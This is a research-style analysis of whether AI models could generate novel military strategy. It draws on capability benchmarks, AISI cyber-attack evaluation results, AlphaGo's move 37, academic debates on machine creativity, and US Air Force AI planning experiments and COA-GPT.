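Epoch AI's index avoids depending on one set of tasks. It combines scores from dozens of tests in a statistical model that gives each AI model an ability and each test a difficulty. In simplified form,

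expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *α* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. For example, if an old model has scores only on easy tests and a new one only on hard tests, Epoch can compare them through models released in between that took both.

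GPT-4 scores about 126 points on this scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. The last increase, 17 points in 13 months, is close to the trend of 14 points a year.

Ratios of these scores are meaningless, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, which puts GPT-5 19% above GPT-4's 126. If Epoch had fixed the same two models at 30 and 50 instead, GPT-4 would have about 26 points and GPT-5 would have nearly twice as many, with every test result unchanged.

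The effect of 14 points on a test score also depends on the model's starting score and the test's *α*. If *α* is 0.1, a model that scores 50% would rise to about 80%, while one that scores 98% would rise to 99.5%. If *α* is 0.05, the model at 50% would reach only 67%.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further, arguing that AI has no measure on which one more unit always means the same improvement. A higher score is evidence that a model is better but doesn't show by how much, and a small rise in score can come with a huge change in what people can use the model for. If he is right, the tests also cannot show whether progress is speeding up. That conclusion seems too strong when several tests, built in different ways, all show faster growth at about the same time. But his argument does refute any claim that models are thirteen times better in general.

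The strongest recent claim that progress has sped up depends on this kind of index. In autumn 2026 four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with access to unreleased models and internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's version of the index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though they were very unsure of that share.

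Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The change is much less clear in publicly available models. The newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts METR's conclusion but says the results from public models alone could be read as steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. METR also notes that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

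### Cyber attacks

AISI's cyber series is the closest of these measures to security work. Each task requires a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. AISI estimates how long each task would take an expert, using measured times for just over a third of them. It then reports a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

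Growth in the models' autonomous cyber capability has sped up sharply. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this capability was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year, and leaving out any one model still gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

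It is hard to say how much better the models are, because only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tests could not show where it would begin to fail. AISI leaves open whether the two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend. It also points out that test results under the token limit understate what models can do, and that without the limit models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

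AISI's larger exercises look more like operations. In one, called The Last Ones, a model that already has a foothold in a simulated company network must carry out a 32-step attack. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also finished a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

A 32-step attack requires a model to keep to a plan, notice failures and try something else, skills that are also useful in a military campaign. But the networks had no defenders to notice the intruder, cut off its access or feed it false information. AISI plans to add active defences, and results with them would be much more informative about war.

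### Work without a clear right answer

The tests behind these growth rates mostly cover programming, mathematics and cyber attacks, where a program can check the answer. Developers use the same kind of checking to train reasoning models, so the tests measure the abilities that training improves most directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

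Some evidence suggests that growth extends beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends. But the horizons differed widely, and much of the data was weaker. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

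According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's own research that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a curve of the shape METR uses to these figures, with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This is growth of about fivefold a year, but the horizon is much shorter than the working week on METR's tests. The calculation is rough because it uses only two points for each month.

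Ramez Naam takes this criticism further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do, and that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, a military staff's work is more like a research department's than a set of self-contained tasks, so the lower figures are the better guide to what a staff would experience.

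METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

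Designing a good test resembles planning a military campaign more than fixing a program does. The designer needs an idea that other experts lack and has to anticipate how a capable model might defeat the test. The models' poor score at test design is therefore a real problem for the forecast, although it comes from one organisation whose own staff were the judges. It is also a single measurement, so it can't show how fast the models are improving at this task. Models went from failing almost all hour-long programming tasks to completing most of them in about two years, so a poor score in 2026 is weak evidence about 2028.

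The evidence supports growth of roughly seven-fold to ten-fold a year since 2024 in the length of self-contained software tasks models can complete, and possibly thirteen-fold over the fastest stretch. For cyber tasks, six-fold a year is a fair estimate up to February 2026 but probably too low since then. No comparable rate exists for judgement, or for any contest with an opponent who adapts. Unlike a working program, a military plan can fail because the opponent anticipates it. Manstein's plan depended on the French not expecting it, and a better-informed French command could have made it a disaster.

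## What would count as a novel strategic insight

Extending these growth rates to original strategy requires first defining what counts as an original strategic idea. Such an idea must be new to competent experts (novelty), work (validity), and matter to the outcome (consequence). An idea can meet two of these criteria and fail the third, and each criterion needs its own kind of evidence.

### New to whom

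In *The Creative Mind*, the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A cadet who had never heard of the 1940 campaign and proposed an attack through the Ardennes would have a psychologically creative idea. The army would gain no new strategy, but it would have reason to watch the cadet, since someone who can reinvent Manstein's plan for that campaign may later devise an original one. The same proposal from a language model would be only weak evidence of that ability, because the model's training text contains many accounts of the campaign.

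For this forecast, an insight must be new to the military profession. This is close to the standard for historical creativity, which requires an idea to be new to all of humanity. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes an AI system built by Google DeepMind, the laboratory Hassabis heads. The system independently arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that other researchers had spent years developing and testing. The result is impressive, but it narrowly misses the standard because the researchers already had the idea.

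In war, it also matters whether the enemy has the same idea. Two armies that put similar questions to the same commercial model may get similar plans, and each could guess what the other will do. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which shared AI designs reduce the variety of thinking that armies need to recognise deception and surprise.

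### Whether it would work

In September 1944, in Operation Market Garden, the Allies landed about 35,000 airborne troops in the Netherlands to seize a chain of bridges so that an armoured corps could drive up a single road and cross the Rhine at Arnhem. The plan was bold, since nobody had tried an airborne operation on that scale, and success might have shortened the war. But it failed. The corps never reached the bridge at Arnhem, and the Allies withdrew the survivors from the far bank after nine days.

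A failure does not prove that a plan was bad, though, and a victory does not prove that it was good. A fairer standard is whether the idea improves on what experts would otherwise have done:

gain = *P*(success with the new idea) − *P*(success with the best existing plan)

The outcome of a single battle is weak evidence of whether the plan behind it was good. If good plans succeed 70% of the time and poor ones 40%, a victory should raise someone's confidence that the plan was good from 50% to only 64%. A victory is stronger evidence when the plan succeeds for the reasons its author gave. Manstein's 1940 plan for invading France does well by this standard, because the Allies advanced into Belgium as he had predicted and the breakthrough at Sedan then cut them off.

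### Whether it would matter

On 20 November 1917 the British army attacked at Cambrai with more than 400 tanks and without the long bombardment that usually warned the defenders. It advanced several miles on the first day. Ten days later the Germans counter-attacked and soon retook much of the ground. The methods were new and they worked, but the battle hardly changed the war. The methods mattered more in 1918, when the Allies used them again with larger forces.

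Some sceptics think that almost no idea could meet this criterion, because weapons and numbers decide wars. The Second World War as a whole supports them, since Germany and Japan won spectacular early campaigns and then lost to a coalition that produced far more of everything. So does a simple mathematical model by Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, who assumed that each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. It follows that

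fighting strength = effectiveness per soldier × (number of soldiers)²

An army with half as many soldiers as its enemy must therefore be four times as effective per soldier to draw. But the same equation also shows how a good plan can let the smaller army win. If 1,000 soldiers fight 1,400 equally good ones all at once, they lose, and about 980 of the enemy survive. If they instead fight the 1,400 as two separate groups of 700, one after the other, they beat the first group with about 714 soldiers left and the second with about 141 left.

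The American political scientist Stephen Biddle made the general case against the sceptics in *Military Power* (2004). He found that measures of material strength predicted the winners of wars little better than a coin toss. He argued that these measures leave out force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons. On his account, armies that succeed against modern firepower have used much the same methods since 1918. They disperse and take cover, move in small units while other troops fire to pin the enemy down, and defend in depth with reserves behind the front. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with three armoured divisions and a huge force of bombers, and a much weaker German force, defending in depth, stopped them.

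Biddle's argument shows that how forces are used can matter more than their size, at least within a campaign. But it supports the forecast less than it first seems to, because armies have been able to read about the methods he describes for a century, and many still can't apply them. The methods require well-trained junior leaders whom the government trusts to act on their own, and an army without such leaders would not benefit from a model's new idea either. Goodwood was also only one battle, and Germany lost the war. The forecast is most plausible for a competent army whose enemy is not overwhelmingly stronger.

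### Move 37

The best-known strategic idea from a machine is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

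There is a strong case that the move was novel. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, says on Google Arts & Culture that it "goes against all conventional teaching". Its effect on the game is less certain. Another professional, An Younggil, called Lee's reply exquisite and thought that control changed hands several times afterwards. Its effect on the profession is clearer, because players of all levels have studied it ever since.

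Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing the move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo could calculate this because its policy network, a neural network, had learned to predict human moves from about 30 million examples. A program that only imitated those players would almost never have made the move. But after learning from human games, AlphaGo improved by playing against versions of itself, and its value network learned to predict the winner from any position.

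During a game, a search program combined the two networks. In the version DeepMind published in *Nature* that January, the search repeatedly explored the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*T* / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is how well the move has turned out in the search so far, *P* is the policy network's estimate of the probability that a human would play it, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, *T* is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant. A move that humans choose 30% of the time starts with a bonus 3,000 times as large as that of a move they choose once in 10,000 times. The common move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it, and after about 3,000 tries the untried rare move's bonus is just as large. If the search then tries the rare move and it turns out well, its *Q* rises and the human probability matters less and less.

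The human games AlphaGo trained on could not have shown that a move like Move 37 was good. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the program must have learned the move's value from self-play, and that another copy trained on the same games might never have explored such moves. DeepMind later removed the human games, and AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero still found new strategies in chess, which people had already analysed heavily with computers. So a program can find new strategies without human games if it has exact rules, a clear winner and a great deal of practice.

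| What AlphaGo had | What a text-trained model has in war |
|---|---|
| Exact rules, which give the position after any move | Written descriptions of weapons, terrain and people, with many gaps |
| A certain winner at the end of every game | Results that take months or years and that historians dispute |
| Hundreds of thousands of practice games | No practice wars, only simulations |
| A board that both players can see | Incomplete reports and an enemy who hides and lies |
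| Records of expert games | A large record of history and doctrine, without most current plans |

A model has a real equivalent only for the last row. A simulation could supply the others, but a model trained in it would learn to win the simulation. Even in Go, self-play left weaknesses. Military Strategy Magazine recounts how an amateur beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by building a large loop of stones while distracting it with moves in a corner. Few strong players would try that against each other, so practice against strong play had not prepared the program.

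People can have ideas like move 37 too. Lee won the fourth game with the help of a move that Google DeepMind also says had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Hassabis treats move 37 as only a glimpse of creativity, and writes that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. Some military innovations are closer to inventing a game than to finding a good move, because they change what the two sides are fighting over or what counts as a weapon. Manstein's plan was more like move 37, since it used existing forces on a known map.

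### The case that models cannot do it

In *Mean Articulation Machines*, published in the journal Strategy Science, McBride (2026) argues that language models in their current form will never make a strategic breakthrough. "Mean" refers loosely to the centre of what people have written. Training gives more weight to patterns that appear often, so a model is good at summarising the common view of a subject. When it writes, it usually picks each token from a short list of likely ones, which McBride says filters out the unusual combinations that new ideas come from.

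McBride uses another of Boden's distinctions to describe the limit of models' creativity. He accepts that models are good at combinatorial creativity, which mixes familiar elements. Transformational creativity changes the rules of a field so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. It requires rejecting something that nearly every source accepts, and by definition the training text contains little or nothing in favour of the new idea.

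McBride's main business example is the 2007 iPhone. The industry believed that a phone needed physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, a lightweight operating system and a plastic screen, and that an expensive one needed the fastest mobile network. Apple rejected all five beliefs at once. If a model in 2006 had given each of Apple's choices an independent 10% chance, it would have proposed all five together once in 100,000 attempts. McBride thinks the model would have described a slightly better BlackBerry. He makes the same argument about Einstein, who had to give up absolute time and the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light.

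McBride argues that telling a model to reject the accepted view doesn't help, because nobody knows in advance which accepted belief is wrong. An officer in 1939 could have asked for plans that broke with doctrine and received a hundred bad ones.

Teppo Felin reaches a similar conclusion in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate among management scholars and others. He imagines a language model trained on everything written up to 1633, when Galileo was on trial for teaching that the Earth goes round the Sun. He says the model would call Galileo's theory wrong. He also cites a study in which venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools became better at picking companies that resembled past successes, but less likely to back the unusual ones that turned into rare, enormous successes.

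The argument does not follow, because common words can express uncommon ideas, as in "Attack through the Ardennes." A model can also reach an unusual conclusion through steps that are each likely given the one before. The 1-in-100,000 calculation fails because the choices depend on one another. Once a designer removes the keyboard, a large touchscreen is the obvious replacement. Similarly, crossing the Meuse near Sedan is no longer strange if a planner has already decided to send the tanks through the Ardennes. The hard part may be a single unlikely step, and a model that makes many attempts will sometimes take it.

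McBride's conclusion is also stronger than his evidence supports. The iPhone and Einstein cases are thought experiments, because nobody had a language model in 2006 or 1905. His clearest experimental evidence comes from tests published in 2023, on models that predate the spread of reasoning training. Those models could decode a common cipher that shifts each letter 13 places but failed when the shift was 2 or 8. He also reports that models in 2025 were still about 20% to 30% behind people on tests of abductive reasoning, which means forming a plausible new explanation from incomplete evidence. That is a weakness in a strategist, but better models could remedy it, and McBride's conclusion depends on a limitation that would persist as models improve. He acknowledges that no benchmark measures truly novel strategy.

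The venture-capital study is harder to dismiss, although it concerns tools that select among ideas rather than language models that generate them. If an army used a model to screen proposals, the model might reject a plan like Manstein's, as the German high command did at first.

### The commander's eye

Another argument is that if insight depends on a commander's trained intuition, a model that has never commanded anything cannot get it by reading about war. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, used the French term *coup d'œil*, literally a glance, for this ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat accept that some of it is inborn talent but stress that officers develop it through education, operational experience and repeated practice in making their own decisions.

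Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry that officers who depend on AI will get too little practice to develop their own judgement. They do not rule out insight from a model, and they set aside whether a machine's recommendations may sometimes be better. Ruling it out would also require showing that only the experience of command can produce insight. AlphaGo is evidence against that, because its value network learned from practice to assess a position in the equivalent of a glance. The stronger version of the argument is that intuition requires practice with accurate feedback, which models lack in war. Most peacetime officers also have little of it and rely on history and exercises instead. Manstein had months to work out his plan, so it did not depend on a quick glance in the middle of a battle.

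The argument does raise the problem that the people judging a model's ideas may not separate the good ones from the bad. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time even when these were plainly wrong. Officers who approve most of what a model suggests will approve foolish plans along with brilliant ones.

### Recombination, training and search

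Karim Lakhani, Felin's opponent in the debate, replies that strokes of genius are rare and that most innovation recombines what people already know. Even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of aviation research and failure. Military history offers many similar examples, such as the German campaign of 1940, which combined tanks, radios, aircraft and the old idea of encirclement, all of which the French knew about. If McBride is right that models are good at combining familiar elements, they may be able to produce much of what soldiers call brilliant strategy.

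Felin objects that recombination doesn't explain how anyone finds the few useful combinations. Forty known elements can form 658,008 different sets of five. A staff that spent ten minutes on each set would need more than 12 years, working day and night. Felin argues that human strategists avoid this search by using a theory of the situation to judge which elements matter. Manstein's theory that the Allies would rush into Belgium made one weak point in the French line much more important than the rest.

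Models also do more than imitate. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, whether or not a person would have produced them. Jessica Hullman, another participant in the debate, points out that developers usually stop this training from moving a model too far from where it started, because its behaviour then becomes unstable. In the standard mathematical form of that restraint, the ideal result of training is

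new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / *β*)

A larger *β* keeps the model closer to its starting point. Suppose that one plan earns a reward of 1, every other plan earns 0, and *β* is 0.1. If the model originally proposed the good plan once in 10,000 attempts, it would propose it about 69% of the time after ideal training. So training can make a rare idea common even with this restraint. But the model must produce the idea during training, and something must recognise that it deserves the reward. Hullman writes that for big decisions where innovation is key, it isn't clear what the right answers to train on would look like.

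A program can find an answer it was not trained on by generating a very large number of candidates, scoring them and keeping the best. Felipe Csaszar argues in the same debate that chess and Go programs succeeded by combining a rough scoring method with an enormous search, and that strategy could work the same way, with some models proposing plans and others attacking them or playing competitors. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches through computer code, found a new way to multiply matrices.

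The accuracy of the scorer limits how useful this search can be. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 contains a real insight, and that the scorer approves 90% of the plans with an insight and 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 plans, it would approve about 100 without an insight and, on average, 0.9 with one. A staff could examine 101 plans, so the search would help, but more than 99% of the approved plans would contain no insight. For half of them to contain one, the scorer would have to approve only about one in 11,000 of the plans without an insight. A computer can check a matrix calculation that reliably. Csaszar calls the lack of a clear signal of success the main bottleneck for AI in strategy, and *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to the journal's special issue, likewise says that adoption depends on verification as well as ability.

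### How to test for insight

One practical method is blind rating, in which officers and models write plans for the same problem and experts score them without knowing which is which. Csaszar proposes scoring novelty, feasibility and expected value separately. He cites a study in which experienced investors rated a model's business plans higher, on average, than plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme. But Hullman cites several studies in which models' ideas were less novel and more incremental than people's.

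Experts may be impressed by good writing, and they may reject the ideas that matter most. Averaging their scores makes this worse, because a plan that ten judges all score 5 out of 10 gets the same average as one that five judges score 9 and five score 1. Felin cites research on start-ups in which disagreement among judges was the best predictor of success. A test for insight should therefore report the spread of scores and include a closer review of plans that divide the panel. Even so, a rating measures what experts believe about a plan and cannot show that it would work.

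Play against a live opponent comes closer to showing whether a strategic idea works. Lakhani suggests tournaments modelled on those of the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs submitted by different people played a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal against one another. Humans, humans with AI, and eventually AI agents alone would face the same strategic problems. The opponent should be free to adapt and play again after seeing the idea. If the advantage disappears in the second game, the idea depended on surprise, but it could still win a real campaign because that is fought only once.

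It takes about 190 games to reliably distinguish a player who wins 60% of the time from one who wins half. Software can easily play that many, but for teams of officers it is slow and expensive. The rules are a bigger problem. *The Knowledge Trap*, a self-published essay by Compound Security Unlocked, points out that every scoring rule and victory condition in a wargame contains somebody's theory of how war works. A model that wins may have found a flaw in that theory. For example, if a game leaves out public opinion, a plan that turned the whole population against the army could get a perfect score.

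Researchers can test models on historical problems because the outcomes are known. A group at the University of Zurich has trained the Ranke-4B models on old books and newspapers, with cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946. Researchers could give a model of this kind, with a cutoff in autumn 1939, the German army's problem and the information its planners had at the time. They could then count how often it proposed attacking through the Ardennes and check whether it gave Manstein's reasons. The reasons matter because there were only a few places to attack, and a model choosing at random among four would pick the Ardennes a quarter of the time.

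Felin treats these models as a real version of his 1633 thought experiment and says they cannot reason usefully about the future, but he gives no test results. A failure would be weak evidence about today's best models, because the Zurich models are far smaller. A success would need checking, because someone who knows how the campaign ended may give away the answer by describing the Ardennes roads in unusual detail. If researchers choose only famous plans that worked, they will reward a model for boldness even though most bold plans fail. A fair set of problems would include bold plans that failed, such as Market Garden, and cases where the conventional plan was best.

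### Leakage and secrecy

Data leakage occurs when a model's training text contains the answer to a test. Any ordinary model's training text includes accounts of the 1940 campaign in France, so the model can produce Manstein's plan from memory. Changing the names of the countries helps a little, but a river, a forest and an army rushing into a neighbouring country may be enough to identify the case. Time-locked models, which are trained only on text from before a set date, reduce the problem, but a preface added later to an old book or a wrongly dated newspaper can still reveal the answer. For recent wars, a model with web search may look up what happened.

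Researchers can look for leakage by comparing a model's results on events from before and after its training data ends. If the problems are equally hard and the model does much better on the earlier ones, it is probably remembering the answers. The safest method is to set a problem that nobody has solved yet, seal the model's answer and the experts' answers, and wait for a war that tests them. That could take years, and the war may never happen.

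Secrecy makes all of these tests harder to interpret. Outside judges cannot tell whether a model's plan is new to the profession, because a defence ministry may already have the same plan in its classified files. An army that got a valuable idea from a model would have strong reason to hide it, at least until it had used it. The British government kept its wartime codebreaking secret until the 1970s, so for almost thirty years historians explained Allied victories without taking it into account.

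The lack of a public example is therefore weak evidence that none exists. If outsiders had a 10% chance of hearing about a success, there would be a 90% chance of their hearing nothing even if one had occurred, so hearing nothing should barely change anyone's opinion. Armed forces also classify embarrassing failures, and companies that sell military AI have little reason to publicise theirs. A published success may be the best of many trials, so readers need to know how many plans the model produced and what happened to the rest.

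## Planning trials and use in war

Armed forces have tested AI planning tools since at least 2023 and used them in a war in 2026. Most published results are about how quickly the tools work and whether their plans are workable, and hardly any are about whether a plan contained an idea that competent officers had not thought of.

### The Air Force experiments at Nellis

The best-known figures come from the U.S. Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each of these two-week experiments, software teams build a planning tool, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, try it in a simulation. A battle laboratory at Nellis Air Force Base hosts the experiments in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Each experiment covers a small part of the Air Force's model of command, which divides command into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's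 *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

| Date | Task for the tools | Speed and volume | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | List the possible and permitted actions against a target or other object | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Errors on par with humans |
| July 2025 | Pick the best weapon for a target | Under 10 seconds, 30 times as many options | Errors on par with humans |
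| September 2025 | Produce courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for humans | Best tool 97% viable, humans 48% |
| May 2026 | All three tasks together | Five or six taskings in the time of one | No figure |
| July 2026 | Recommend actions and produce courses of action | No figure | No figure |

The official account comes from Deb Henley, who writes for the public affairs office of the Air Force wing behind the laboratory. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) explains that in the first experiment, the battle managers worked through one scenario without the new software and then a similar one with it. This gives a human baseline, but some of the improvement could come from practice. The May 2026 figure has the same problem, because in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026),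 a captain compares his team's output using the tool with its output a week earlier.

Accounts of the speed-up in the July 2025 trial differ. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team in charge of the series, said that the machines were sixteen times faster. A Space Force general on the same team said that the tools produced ten courses of action in about 8 seconds while the operators produced three in about 16 minutes, which makes the tools 120 times faster in total time. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a figure of 400 times per plan.

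Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. That is about 300 for each problem, but combining a few options that an experienced officer would recognise can produce that many. For example, six aircraft, five weapons, five sensors and two times of attack can be combined in 300 ways.

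Some of the solutions were wrong in ways that only a specialist would notice. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. One company's tool was right about 70% of the time, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 solutions would contain about 90 bad ones. Checking the list at a minute per solution would take an officer five hours, so the tools also ranked their recommendations by how well they fitted the commander's intent.

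### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

In September 2025 the task was to produce complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, routes and timing. Six companies and one team of military programmers built tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

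Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes the standard as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the makeup of the force. Henley does not say who scored the plans, by what rules, or how many there were.

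If the percentages are simple shares of plans, the best tool must have produced at least 29 plans (28 out of 29 rounds to 97%) and the humans at least 21 (10 out of 21 rounds to 48%). Even with samples that small, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand experiments, after allowing for the choice of the best tool out of seven. This calculation treats each plan as independent, which may overstate the evidence, since one crew may repeat the same mistake. The gap is still probably real, but its cause is less clear because the comparison favoured the machine in several ways.

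Henley compares the best of seven tools with typical human performance, and gives no average for the tools or result for the best crew. The company behind the best tool had also prepared its data thoroughly. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the company had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written material into a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the situation changed.

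The experiment deliberately had people work outside their training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and cyber attacks. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target, and had an hour to solve the problems. Ohlund said people became overwhelmed and forgot figures, whereas the computer did not forget. So the experiment measured memory under stress as well as planning skill.

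The simulation also could not fully model weather effects such as a closed airfield, so human controllers announced them. Weather had led a tool to make mistakes in July, so the 97% figure may leave out a common source of error.

None of the tools was ready for operational use, according to Ohlund, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, described some of the output as "80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

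The September result is strong evidence of validity for well-prepared problems of this size. It provides no evidence about novelty, because nobody scored the plans for it. Judges who relied on accepted practice could even give a new idea a low score for tactical validity, as they might have done with Manstein's. Henley does not report whether any of the plans won a simulated battle, so the experiment also provides no evidence about consequence.

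One participant, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, did describe something like a new idea. He told DefenseScoop in July 2025 that when he needed sensors on a target he automatically thought of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft, but a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He valued such software for suggesting options "you wouldn't have otherwise thought of". In Boden's terms this is psychological creativity, because the option was new to him, although satellite operators already knew about it. A tool that gives every battle manager all the other specialists' knowledge would be very useful but would still fall short of the forecast.

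Later experiments may be more informative. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that Ohlund wants future experiments to present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer and to continue work on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does.

### Was the best tool a language model?

The software that scored 97% may not have been a large language model. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund said the Air Force specified the outputs it wanted and left the design of the tools entirely to industry. The Air Force has not named the companies or described the software.

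Some teams appear to have used language models. Ohlund said that nobody had observed hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and that the risk was greatest with language models unfamiliar with military jargon. According to Defense and Munitions, the company Raft says it demonstrated a system containing language models at a DASH event. Neither statement shows which tool was best in September.

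Other details fit older kinds of software at least as well. A conventional program can list combinations of aircraft, weapons and routes, discard those that break a limit on fuel or timing, and rank the rest. It would easily produce thousands of solutions an hour. A system could also use both, with a language model to read the briefing and a conventional program to do the calculations.

If the result came mostly from a conventional program, it has no bearing on how fast language models are improving. If it came from a language model, it shows that models could already apply a long list of constraints reliably in 2025, provided that people had prepared the data. Either way, the tasks changed from one experiment to the next and the Air Force published no viability figures for 2026, so the series does not give a growth rate to compare with the thirteen-fold figure.

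### How a language model drafts a course of action

*COA-GPT* is a better guide to the method, because its developers published their instructions to the model. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, built the system at the U.S. Army's research laboratory around two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They did not retrain the model. Everything it needed to know about the task went into the prompt, the text that it reads before it answers. The process has five steps:

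1. The prompt tells the model that it is a military commander's assistant. It includes extracts from doctrine on six forms of manoeuvre, such as the flank attack and the envelopment, and on offensive and defensive tasks. It also sets the exact format for orders.
2. The staff adds the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of every known unit on both sides with its type and map coordinates.
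3. The model writes several courses of action. Each has a name, a short explanation and one order for every friendly unit, which either moves to a point and fights whatever it meets or attacks a particular enemy unit.
4. A program draws the chosen plan on a map. A person comments on it in ordinary language, and the model writes a new version. This can happen several times.
5. Once the person approves the plan, a simulator runs it repeatedly and records a score and the losses on each side.

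The first draft takes seconds, and the whole exchange takes a few minutes. Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The researchers report that the system produced sound plans faster than a human expert or programs trained by reinforcement learning.

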